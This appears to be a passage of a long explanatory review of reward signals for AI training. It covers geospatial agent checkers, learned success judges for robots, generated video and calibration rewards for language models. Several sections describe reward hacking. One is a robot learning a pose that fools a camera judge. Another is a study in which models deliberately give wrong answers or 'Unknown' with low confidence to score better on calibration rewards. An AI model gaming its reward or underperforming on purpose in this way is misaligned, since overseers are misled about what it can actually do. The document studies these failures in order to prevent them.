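|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth-Bench | 64.9 | 68.1 | 95.5 | 69.6 |
| ThinkGeo | 21.1 | 23.6 | 93.4 | 71.2 |
| TerraLogic | 26.4 | 31.4 | 96.8 | 75.5 |

Far fewer errors reached the answer, but accuracy improved much less. On Earth-Bench, the agent answered 8 more of the 248 questions correctly. In 520 tasks across the three tests, the checker accepted a finding after asking for more evidence, but the agent still gave a wrong answer in 274 of those tasks. Later steps may have failed, or the accepted finding may have been wrong. The checker is a copy of the agent's model, so it may misread an image in the same way even with more evidence. Checking used fairly little extra computation, adding 19 per cent to the text the models processed on Earth-Bench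 and 4 per cent to the average time.

### Limits of automatic checks

A rule can catch an error only if the correct condition appears in the data or in the task. The table applies this to the flood analysis.

| Error | Effect on the area | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Old pixel size after resampling | 3 km² instead of 12 | The file's metadata |
| Measuring in Web Mercator | 48 km² instead of 12 | The file's metadata |
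| Earlier image from the dry season | 15 km² instead of 12 | Image dates and knowledge of the local seasons |
| Cloud shadow marked as water | Too large | Radar or ground observations |
| Water hidden under trees | Too small | Ground observations or some types of radar |

Mistakes about time windows fall between the easy and the hard cases. One Earth-Bench question was about the trend in the annual average land temperature of the Ganges Delta from 2015 to 2020. Earth-Agent used a single image from 1 January of each year and found a rise of 0.58 degrees a year. RSure-Agent averaged all 161 images by year, found a fall of 1.45 degrees a year and chose the correct option. Neither trend was statistically significant. A rule that compares the dates of the images with the period in the question could catch Earth-Agent's mistake.

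An agent can notice that data are missing and still answer incorrectly. Another question required the average land temperature of the Sahara from June to September 2018, but the files contained only seven images, none from September. RSure-Agent noticed this before its first tool call. It computed the average of the images it had, 314.0 kelvin, and the checker accepted the figure as a correct average of those images. The agent had to choose one of the listed options, so it picked the nearest, 314.6, but the reference answer was 312.0.

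A misread image is harder to detect because all the metadata can be correct. Munir and colleagues warn that a water-mapping model may get worse without any sign of trouble when it is used in a region or season unlike those in its training data. They suggest comparing optical images with radar, which works through cloud, and adjusting the model with a few labelled images from the new region. Agreement between sensors is useful evidence but not proof, since smooth tarmac can look as dark as calm water on radar.

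Ground observations at randomly chosen points would give an external check without a survey of the whole flood. Suppose the agent maps 12 square kilometres as flooded and the surrounding 88 as dry, and surveyors visit 200 points in each part. If they find water at 180 points in the first and 4 in the second, the estimated flood area is

0.90 × 12 + 0.02 × 88 = 12.6 square kilometres

with a margin of error of roughly 1.8 either way. Most of this margin comes from the part mapped as dry, where each of the four wet points stands for almost half a square kilometre. With even a modest number of floods surveyed like this, a trainer could reward closeness to the estimated area and leave the pixel sizes and projections to rules.

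## Robots and generated video: rewards from models that judge success

A robot that learns by trial and error needs a success or failure signal after every attempt, and its movements alone may not show whether the attempt worked. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) give the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. They stress that completing a task depends on the physical effects of the robot's actions, such as changes in objects and contact, and not on whether the sequence of actions is plausible. The reward therefore has to come from something that observes those effects.

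### Where a robot's reward comes from

A simulator stores the position of every object, so a program can compute a reward directly. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, used this one as a comparison for a simulated arm that pushes a block to a goal:

reward = −0.2 × (distance from arm to block) − (distance from block to goal)

The first term encourages the arm to approach the block before the arm has moved it. The second is a position reward, like those for pointing at objects. Fu and colleagues note that this formula usually can't be computed on a real robot, because the block's position is unknown.

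Developers can reward something easier to measure than success, but it may be the wrong thing. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested such a reward on a real robot arm that had to drape a cloth over a box. The reward came from an external measurement, but it depended only on the distance between the gripper and its correct final position, not on the state of the cloth. The gripper moved there in a straight line and failed to drape the cloth.

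A success classifier is a neural network that estimates the probability that a camera image shows success at one task. Developers train it on examples of success and failure. A vision-language model can score many tasks without new examples, because it takes the instruction as input along with a video of the attempt. Neither method measures forces, and Gao and colleagues point out that an image can show an object's shape but leave its mass, friction or contact uncertain.

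Both kinds of judge are separate from the policy, but the policy can still find attempts that they score wrongly.

### How a judge with a good record can fail

Suppose a robot has to put a toy on a towel. Its usual method works half the time, and the judge always scores that method correctly. Occasionally, the robot holds the toy above the towel in a pose that looks like success from the camera's angle. The pose never succeeds, but the judge passes it 90 per cent of the time. The average reward is 0.5 for the usual method and 0.9 for the pose, so training favours the pose.

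For a policy fully trained under a KL penalty with β = 0.05, the difference of 0.4 in average reward multiplies the odds of choosing the pose by e^(0.4/0.05), or about 2,980. The results below assume that the robot used the pose in 2 per cent of its attempts before training.

| Share of attempts (%) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Robot uses the pose | 2 | 98 |
| Judge reports success | 51 | 89 |
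| Toy ends up on the towel | 49 | 1 |
| Judge's verdict is correct | 98 | 11 |

The judge was right on 98 per cent of the attempts recorded before training. Its accuracy then fell sharply, even though the judge itself hadn't changed, because the policy shifted to attempts that the judge usually got wrong.

Training favours the pose whenever the judge passes it more often than the real method succeeds. If the real method worked 95 per cent of the time, it would earn more reward than the pose, and training would favour it instead. A judge's mistakes are therefore most dangerous while the robot is still bad at the task. Training can't reinforce the pose if the robot never tries it, so the starting policy and the amount of exploration also matter.

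### Retraining the classifier as the policy learns

Fu and colleagues addressed this problem with variational inverse control with events (VICE). The user supplies examples of successful outcomes. After each round of practice, the trainer updates the classifier to distinguish those examples from the states the current policy has reached, then trains the policy on the updated classifier's output.

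A simplified classifier shows why this works. If it trains on equal numbers of success examples and policy images, its ideal output for an image is

score = e / (e + v)

where e is the share of that kind of image among the examples and v is its share among the policy's images. (VICE's own formula also includes the probabilities of the policy's actions.) Suppose all the examples show the toy on the towel, while 60 per cent of the policy's images show the false pose and 10 per cent show real success. The pose scores 0 / (0 + 0.6) = 0, and real success scores 1 / (1 + 0.1) = 0.91.

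The trainer treats every policy image as a failure, even those that show success. This does limited harm because even if the policy eventually succeeds every time, the score for success falls only to 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5, still above the score of any failure. But a success that looks unlike all the examples scores zero, as failures do.

In simulation, VICE did better than a fixed classifier trained on success examples and states from a random policy. A four-legged robot that started 3 metres from its goal ended an average of 0.64 metres away with VICE and 2.71 metres away with the fixed classifier. With a correct reward of 1 inside the goal area and 0 elsewhere, it ended 1.61 metres away. VICE can beat this correct reward because its score rises gradually as the robot nears the goal, just as a distance reward guides a pointing model that has not yet hit its target.

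Singh and colleagues adapted VICE to real robots and added labels from a person. At regular intervals, the robot showed the person the recent image that the classifier rated most likely to be a success, and the person marked it as a success or a failure. Asking about the images on which the classifier was least certain worked less well. A policy is trained to get high scores, so the mistakes it exploits are failures that the classifier scores as successes, and these are among the highest-scoring images.

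The table gives success rates in per cent over ten trials. The person answered between 25 and 75 questions per task.

| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | Questions only | VICE with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0 | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Put a book on a shelf | 0 | 60 | 0 | 100 |

The shelf had several empty slots, so successful attempts could look different. Questions may have helped VICE there by adding confirmed successes to the examples, although the experiment did not isolate that effect.

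### Why a fixed classifier sometimes works

In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) got much better results with classifiers that they trained before the policy started learning. Their system, HIL-SERL, learned tasks such as inserting a memory card into a motherboard, fitting a timing belt and assembling a shelf. For each classifier, an operator controlled the robot by hand for about five minutes and typically recorded 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure. In some tasks, the operator also collected images that the classifier got wrong. The classifiers were 95 to 99 per cent accurate on evaluation data.

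Even at that accuracy, false successes can add up because the robot receives images ten times a second. If a classifier wrongly passed 3 per cent of failure images and its mistakes were independent, a failed attempt of 100 images would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one false success. Real mistakes tend to cluster in similar images, so a false success is less likely in the average attempt, but the policy can learn to produce the kind of image that the classifier wrongly passes.

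Even so, HIL-SERL reached a success rate of 100 per cent on every task, usually after one to two and a half hours of training, while imitation of human demonstrations averaged 49.7 per cent. For one task, knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip, a person judged each attempt. The computer started up after the robot had assembled the motherboard, which was a check that did not depend on the classifiers.

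Human help during training probably made the fixed classifiers safer. The policy learned from 20 to 30 demonstrations on most tasks, and an operator took over when it got stuck or reached a bad state. This help let the policy earn more reward from real success early in training and kept the robot away from many states the classifier had never seen. Inserted cards and assembled shelves may also be easier to recognise than a mug fully on a coaster. Luo and colleagues did not compare fixed and updated classifiers, so it is unclear which of these differences mattered most.

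### Training a general judge on added failures

Building a separate classifier for each task takes repeated work. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models to judge many tasks on many robots. A later paper, *Large Reward Models* (2026), cites several other models of this kind, including Robometer, which learns from comparisons between attempts.

Lee and colleagues first compared three kinds of score in a simulator. They trained judges to predict success or failure, continuous progress, or progress on a scale from 1 to 5, then trained policies on the judges' scores and used the simulator to measure true success. Both progress scores worked nearly as well as the simulator's own reward, while the learned success-or-failure score did clearly worse. They chose the five-point scale because people can apply it more consistently than a continuous one. A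 score of 1 means no relevant change, 3 means good progress with a major requirement unmet, and 5 means complete success.

Most of their training videos came from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations in which the robot almost always succeeds. A judge trained only on successes could learn to give every video a 5. Lee and colleagues created failures from these videos in two ways:

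- They changed the instruction and kept the video. If the robot puts a pepper in a pot on the stove, the same video shows partial progress on "place pepper in the shelf" and none on "clean the pot on the stove".
- They kept the instruction and cut the video short, so that it ended before the robot had finished.

A vision-language model compared each new label with the scoring rules and discarded those that did not fit. The researchers also added videos from RoboArena, where people had scored real successes and failures. The training set contained 45,072 examples.

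The added failures made the scores much more accurate. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model's scores were off by an average of 1.03 points on the researchers' test. Training on RoboArena and the original successes raised this error to 1.45. Adding changed instructions lowered it to 1.08, and adding shortened videos lowered it to 0.85.

However, the test contains the same kinds of artificial failure as the training set. On the RoboArena videos, which contain real failures, the error was 0.80 without the added examples and 0.81 with them. The added examples taught the model to judge videos from many robots and to take the instruction into account, but these results do not show that they improved its recognition of real failures. When a failure is created by changing the instruction, the video still shows a competent robot, never a gripper slipping off a handle. A shortened video may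 be closer to a real failure, since it can end with a toy hovering above a towel.

### Results against larger models

The table gives the average error of selected models on the five-point scale, where lower is better.

| Judge | Whole test | RoboArena videos |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.85 | 1.23 |
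| Qwen3-VL 8B (starting model for RoboReward 8B) | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

RoboReward 8B had the lowest error of 22 models, although its lead over GPT-5 mini was small. A person checked every test example, but only after seeing the proposed score and GPT-5 mini's explanation of it, which may have influenced the decision. The general models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

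Performance varied widely between robots and settings. RoboReward 8B's error was 0.10 on one set of videos and 1.39 on a set from a two-armed robot.

Average error can also hide the mistakes that matter most in training. A judge that gave 5 instead of 1 to a tenth of all attempts, and scored the rest correctly, would have an average error of only 0.4, lower than any model's in the table. But a policy trained on its scores could learn to repeat the attempts that wrongly got a 5. A judge that scored every attempt one point too low, except those that already deserved the minimum, would have a larger average error but do much less harm, because it would still rank most attempts correctly.

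In simulation, judges with lower error on held-out videos led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. Lee and colleagues conclude that accuracy on recorded data helps predict how well a reward will work. Such accuracy is reasonable evidence for choosing between judges but, as the false pose shows, it cannot guarantee that a particular judge is safe to optimise against.

### Training a real robot on the scores

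Lee and colleagues then used RoboReward 8B to train a real robot arm on two tasks that were new to the judge. The training algorithm steers an existing policy by choosing the random noise from which the policy generates each movement. For comparison, they also trained the robot on scores from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google robotics model, and on a person's verdict of success or failure. The table gives success rates in per cent over 20 trials.

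| Reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5 | 10 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10 | 45 |
| RoboReward 8B | 50 | 80 |
| Person | 75 | 90 |

A learned judge was therefore good enough to train a real robot. On the first task, the policy trained on RoboReward had five fewer successes than the one trained by a person, and on the second it had two fewer. Chance could explain these gaps. It beat the policy trained with Gemini by eight and seven successes, which is harder to attribute to chance in the trials. But the paper gives only one result for each reward and task, so it does not show how much results would vary between training runs.

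The experiment also left out GPT-5 mini, the closest competitor. On test videos from Berkeley Bridge, which use the same family of robot arm, GPT-5 mini had an error of 0.53, against 0.77 for RoboReward 8B and 1.00 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, so its rewards might have trained this robot at least as well as RoboReward 8B's.

Gemini's mistakes resembled those in the worked example. It gave 5 to an attempt in which the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut, but only 2 to one in which the drawer opened. It also gave 5 when the robot was still holding the monkey above the towel. When Lee and colleagues asked for a description of the closed-drawer video, the model described the objects correctly but wrongly reported that the fingers had closed around the handle and pulled. It seems to have filled in what usually happens. A judge that does this will tend to reward attempts that look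 like the start of a success. The examples do not show whether the trained policy learned to repeat these failures.

### Generated video

A model that generates video can also train on a judge's score, but a video can look convincing and still get the physics wrong. For example, a real ball dropped from 1.25 metres speeds up all the way down and lands in about half a second, but a generated video might show it falling at a constant speed. If the frames are sharp, with correct shadows and no flicker, a judge of visual quality could give this video the same score as a correct one. Training would then not favour the correct video.

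A program can check this kind of motion without a real recording. An object that falls from rest with constant acceleration covers distances in the ratio 1 : 3 : 5 : 7 in successive equal time intervals, whatever the strength of gravity or the scale of the picture. At constant speed, the ratio is 1 : 1 : 1 : 1. A reward could measure how close the generated motion comes to 1 : 3 : 5 : 7.

This reward would still miss many physical errors. The ball could pass through the table, or fall with the Moon's gravity in a scene set on Earth. The program also needs a tracker to find the ball in each frame, and the generator might learn to produce blurred or oddly shaped balls for which the tracker reports the right positions. Training on several measurements would make this harder, but only a separate test on other physical effects, such as collisions and liquids, would show whether the model had learned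 more than how to make balls fall. The robot experiments do not settle how often realism and physical validity diverge, because none of them trained a video generator.

Generated video can also lead to wrong rewards when the judge is accurate. If a robot practises in generated video, a drawer may slide open before the gripper touches it. The judge correctly reports that the drawer is open, and the policy learns a movement that would not open a real drawer.

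### Simulators as external checks

Physical simulators are one way to address this problem. They compute motion from equations instead of predicting what it should look like, so their results provide an external check. Within the simulation, a block's recorded position is correct by definition.

The verdict applies to the real world only to the extent that the simulated physics matches it. Contact is a common source of error. Suppose two fingers hold an object that weighs 5 newtons. The most weight they can support is 2 × μ × F, where F is the force from each finger and μ is the friction coefficient. If μ is 0.5 in the simulator, pressing with 5.5 newtons per finger supports up to 5.5 newtons, so the grip holds. If the real surface is smoother and μ is 0.4, the same grip supports only 4.4 newtons and the object slips. Developers often vary friction at random during simulated training so that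 the policy learns a firmer grip, but this helps only if the true value lies within the chosen range.

Timing can cause similar errors. Gao and colleagues point out that the world keeps changing while a robot senses and computes. If a mug moves at 20 centimetres a second and the robot takes 0.15 seconds to respond, the mug will be 3 centimetres from where the robot saw it. A simulator that pauses while the policy computes does not penalise this delay.

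Some conditions for success may not exist in the simulation. Gao and colleagues note that when a robot washes a cup, successful motions do not establish that the cup is clean. A simulator without dirt can check that the sponge touched every part of the cup, but a policy could pass that check without pressing hard enough to clean the cup.

Trials on the real robot can reveal all of these errors, but they take time and may damage equipment. A small number can be enough to detect a serious failure. In the example of the toy and the towel, a person who watched 20 attempts after training would probably see at most one success, while the judge would have passed about 18.

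## Stated confidence: why rewarding correct answers does not teach a model its uncertainty

Judging a model's stated confidence takes many answers and the outcome of each. A person who watches a robot try to put a toy on a towel can see whether that attempt worked, but not whether the model was right to state 70 per cent confidence beforehand, since both success and failure are possible at 70 per cent. Most rewards for training language models do not depend on stated confidence, even when they score every answer correctly.

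### Two scores for confidence

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It states 90 per cent confidence in five answers, of which four are right, and 60 per cent in the other five, of which two are right. The expected calibration error weights the gap in each band by its share of the answers:

0.5 × |0.9 − 0.8| + 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.4| = 0.15

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. For the same ten answers it is

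(4 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9² + 2 × 0.4² + 3 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.225

If the model had stated 60 per cent for all ten answers, its calibration error would have been zero, but its Brier score would have been worse, at 0.24, because the Brier score depends partly on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that always states 50 per cent has a Brier score of 0.25, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) points out.

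The Brier score also rewards honesty. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states q, the expected squared error is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term depends on q, and it is smallest when q equals p. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The absolute difference between confidence and outcome is not one. When p is 0.6, honestly stating 60 per cent confidence gives an expected difference of 0.48, while stating 100 per cent gives a lower one of 0.40. For an agent, p must also account for the chance that a tool returned a wrong result.

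### Why guessing pays more than abstaining

If a reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", its expected value is the probability p that the answer is correct, regardless of the confidence the model states.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the first author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer or an abstention scores 0, guessing a random date has an expected reward of 1/365, or about 0.003, which is slightly more than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this kind of scoring, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes, as long as at least one possible answer has some chance of being right.

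In GRPO, this small advantage affects the update directly. Suppose four of eight rollouts say "I don't know" and the other four guess, each with a 10 per cent chance of being right. In about 34 of every 100 such groups, at least one guess is correct. Training then reinforces the correct guesses and discourages the abstentions exactly as much as the wrong guesses. In the other 66 groups, all rewards are zero and nothing changes, so abstention is never reinforced.

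The evidence that Kalai and colleagues present is mostly about tests. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. They argue that developers choose models and training methods by these scores and so favour models that guess. Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then has an expected score of

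p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50 per cent needs a penalty of 1 point, and one of 90 per cent needs 9. (For 75 per cent the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 short factual questions. Each model wrote two answers, judged whether they agreed, and abstained if they did not. This safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49 to 42 per cent, so it would count as a failure if models were marked on accuracy alone. With a penalty of 1 point for each error, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. The other three models also lost accuracy and gained in score. When the question stated the penalty, the safeguard raised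 the score of all four models at every penalty tested. Without it, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering.

This experiment involved no training, so it shows which behaviour each scoring method favours, not what training with that method would produce. It also shows that agreement is useful for deciding whether a model should answer. Agreement eventually leads to collapse when used as a reward, but here the model was not updated, so it could not learn to agree with itself.

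### What sharpening does to calibration

Training with a reward that ignores confidence can still change how confident a model appears. Developers often estimate confidence from the model's probabilities or from how many of its attempts agree, and training changes both.

Suppose a model has two candidate answers to every problem. It gives the likelier one a probability of 60 per cent, and that answer is right on 60 per cent of problems, so the model is perfectly calibrated. Majority-vote training then sharpens the model's answer distribution through the same ideal updates as in the mathematics example, with β = 1.

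| Ideal updates | Probability of the favourite | Accuracy of one attempt | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Limit | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Accuracy rises by 8 points, to 60 per cent, because the model stops giving its second choice and puts all its probability on one answer per problem. Its confidence rises by 40 points, to 100 per cent, although training has added no knowledge. The calibration error is then 0.4. Rewarding self-certainty raises confidence even more directly.

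The confidence a model states in words is a separate output, so a model that always answers 41 could still add that it is only 60 per cent sure. A reward for correctness gives it no reason to add this and no direct reason to claim certainty, so experiments are needed to find out what happens to stated confidence.

### A reward for being right and knowing it

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier term to the usual reward. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model write an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

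reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. The last column below gives the average reward for an answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

In general, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². It is highest when the model states a confidence of p, which gives p², or 0.36 here, while claiming certainty gives 0.20. Since p² grows with p, the model also maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

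This second incentive requires the correctness term. With the Brier term alone, a model that accurately states its probability p of being correct has an expected reward of −p(1 − p), which is −0.24 at p = 0.6. It would get a higher reward, 0, by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence in it.

Another proper scoring rule, the log score, gives ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Adding it to the correctness reward fails in the same way. A surely wrong answer with confidence near zero earns about 0, while an answer with an even chance of being right, given with an honest confidence of 0.5, earns 0.5 + ln 0.5 on average, or about −0.19. A larger bonus for correct answers does not fully solve the problem, because the log score has no lower limit. With a bonus of λ, the expected reward still falls as the chance of being right rises from zero to 1/(1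 + e^λ), which is about 0.27 for a bonus of 1 and 0.007 for a bonus of 5. The Brier term cannot exceed 1, so a bonus of 1 is always enough for it.

### What RLCR changed

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics. For comparison, they trained a separate model to estimate whether each answer was right.

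| Training | HotpotQA accuracy (%) | HotpotQA calibration error | Other tests, accuracy (%) | Other tests, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| Correct answers only | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| Correct answers, with separate estimator | 63.0 | 0.07 | 53.9 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |

RLCR lost about 1 point of accuracy on HotpotQA but nearly eliminated the calibration error there. It did slightly better than the separate estimator, which needs a second large model.

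If a model always claims certainty, its calibration error and Brier score both equal its error rate. The model rewarded only for correct answers fits this pattern. On HotpotQA, it was wrong 37 per cent of the time and both scores were 0.37. Its confidence there was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. On the other tests, it was wrong 46 per cent of the time and both scores were 0.46.

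On HotpotQA, ordinary training lowered calibration error from 0.53 to 0.37, because the starting model was already very overconfident and accuracy rose by 23 points. The abstract's claim that ordinary training harms calibration holds only for the other tests. Training on correct answers left the model claiming certainty, which matters more on questions where it has not become accurate.

As a measure of confidence, the probabilities of the answer's tokens had a calibration error of 0.36, nearly as bad as the model's stated confidence, but they ranked right answers above wrong ones better than RLCR's stated confidence did. Damani and colleagues explain that the model usually settles on an answer while reasoning, so it gives the answer's tokens probabilities close to 1 when it writes them. With a few hundred labelled answers, a developer could probably map these inflated probabilities to realistic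 ones.

Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward rather than the prompt. When the model rewarded for correct answers was told to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When the RLCR model skipped this analysis, its error rose from 0.03 to 0.09 and its response shrank from 249 tokens to 113.

A second experiment used 15,000 mathematics problems. Accuracy on mathematics was almost the same with RLCR as with the ordinary reward (72.7 and 72.9 per cent), but calibration error was 0.10 with RLCR, compared with 0.26 with the ordinary reward. A short warm-up on 500 written analyses of uncertainty lowered the error to 0.08, but accuracy on other subjects dropped from 50.9 to 43.8 per cent.

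Outside its training domain, RLCR remained unreliable. Its calibration error of 0.21 is what a model would have if it always stated 77 per cent confidence and was right 56 per cent of the time. Damani and colleagues also added up the model's confidence in the different answers it gave to the same question. Only one answer can be right, so the total should not exceed 1. It stayed close to 1 on HotpotQA but was often higher on other datasets. The stated confidence was still useful for choosing an answer by majority vote over several attempts, where weighting each vote by its confidence gave better accuracy than counting the votes equally.

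### Models that give up to look calibrated

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose affects training in practice. They use the term "confidence reward hacking" for when a model deliberately gives a wrong answer or abstains, with low confidence, because this earns more reward than trying to answer correctly. (This is a different group from the one that studied errors in majority votes.)

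The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after training with a range of rewards. The problems are the hardest in Big-Math, the easiest in DeepMath-103K, and three levels of difficulty in a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs.

| Reward | Big-Math, hard | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3 | 53.1 | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
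| Brier term only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Correctness − Brier term (as in RLCR) | 31.2 | 51.1 | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Correctness − 2 × Brier term | 31.9 | 0.0 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Correctness + log score | 27.5 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| Correctness + 0.19 × log score | 31.4 | 53.3 | 62.7 | 42.0 | 20.9 |

When trained on the Brier term alone, the model stopped giving any correct answers. By the end of training with a hackable reward, it might respond "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A model that does this every time has a calibration error of zero and a perfect Brier score, so neither metric is very useful without accuracy.

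Doubling the Brier term brought the problem back. The expected reward for an honest answer becomes p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 0.5, so the model gets more reward by giving up on any question it would probably get wrong. With the full log score, the threshold is about 0.65. On HotpotQA, the doubled term cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as expected if the model gives up selectively.

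The thresholds do not predict every result. The model solved only about a third of the hard Big-Math problems, well below both thresholds, yet the doubled Brier term hardly lowered its accuracy there. On DeepMath, the same reward led it to give up on every problem, including easy ones that it could solve about half the time. Training can reinforce giving up only after the model has done so in some rollouts, which may explain why it learned to give up in one run but not in another. Tan and colleagues leave the question of when this happens to future work.

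They also work out which rewards give the model no incentive to answer wrongly. One way to build such a reward uses the exam penalties from *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Suppose the model states its confidence, an examiner then draws a threshold t, and the answer counts only if the confidence is above t. A right answer that counts earns 1 and a wrong one loses t/(1 − t). Averaging over any distribution of thresholds gives a reward of this kind. If the examiner draws t with density 2(1 − t), so that low thresholds are more common, the average is exactly the RLCR reward.

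Other spreads of thresholds make the model lean towards overconfidence or underconfidence, and the trained models mostly leaned as predicted. But a reward can meet all of Tan and colleagues' conditions for a safe incentive and still produce lower accuracy than training on correctness alone. One such reward, which gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, left accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems at 33.1 per cent, 20 points lower. The theory describes what a fully trained model should do, and a training run may never reach that point.

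Results from forecasting also support keeping the correctness term. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) compares rewards for questions about future events without answer options. Adding correctness to the Brier term raised accuracy without worsening the Brier score on the validation set, and the model answered "Unknown" only about 4 per cent of the time.

### Confidence in several answers

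A user who sees one answer with a well-calibrated confidence of 60 per cent still does not know what the other possibilities are. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to list three different answers in one response, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average squared error of the three confidences. In one example, a patient has a fever and is coughing up blood, and the model gives confidences of 0.40 for tuberculosis, 0.30 for pneumonia and 0.30 for bronchitis.

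The experiments used medical cases from DDXPlus, HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, and short programming tasks from MBPP. The table gives the calibration error for each model's highest-ranked answer, or for its only answer if it gives just one.

| Training | DDXPlus | HotpotQA | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, correctness only | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| One answer, RLCR | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
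| Three answers, correctness only | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Three answers with confidence | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

On the medical cases, the three-answer model that states its confidence was well calibrated and listed an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses per response. Three separate responses from the one-answer RLCR model contained an average of 0.65 between them and used more than twice as many tokens. However, the three-answer model's top answer was right less often, 43 per cent of the time compared with 55 per cent for the one-answer model.

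DDXPlus supplies a list of conditions that are plausible given the patient's symptoms, and the trainer counts a diagnosis as correct if its name matches one on the list. A confidence of 0.40 in tuberculosis is therefore the estimated chance that the list includes tuberculosis, not the chance that the patient has it.

On HotpotQA, calibration was worse when the model gave three answers than when it gave one with RLCR. Puri and colleagues found that the three confidences tended to add up to 1. Fewer than 30 per cent of responses contained the right answer, so honest confidences would usually have added up to much less. The reward favours honest confidences, since each has its own squared error. But GRPO only compares sampled rollouts, so if the confidences in every rollout add up to about 1, the model gets no signal that a lower total would score higher.

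### The labels these rewards still need

Every reward in this section that improved calibration depends on whether the answer is correct. A person or an automated grader therefore has to mark each answer, though nobody has to decide the right confidence for it, which saves work.

A majority vote cannot replace the correct answer as the label in RLCR. Suppose the model counts five boats in the harbour photograph on every attempt, when there are six. Answering five with full confidence earns the maximum reward of 1 if the label is the majority vote, but −1 if it is the true count. With the vote as the label, the Brier term would train the model to state accurately how likely its answer is to agree with its other attempts, and sharpening pushes that probability towards 1.

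Marking errors also distort the confidence a model learns to state. If a text-matching program rejects one in ten correct answers because of their wording, a model that is right 80 per cent of the time learns to state 72 per cent confidence. Tan and colleagues list such noise as a limitation of their work.

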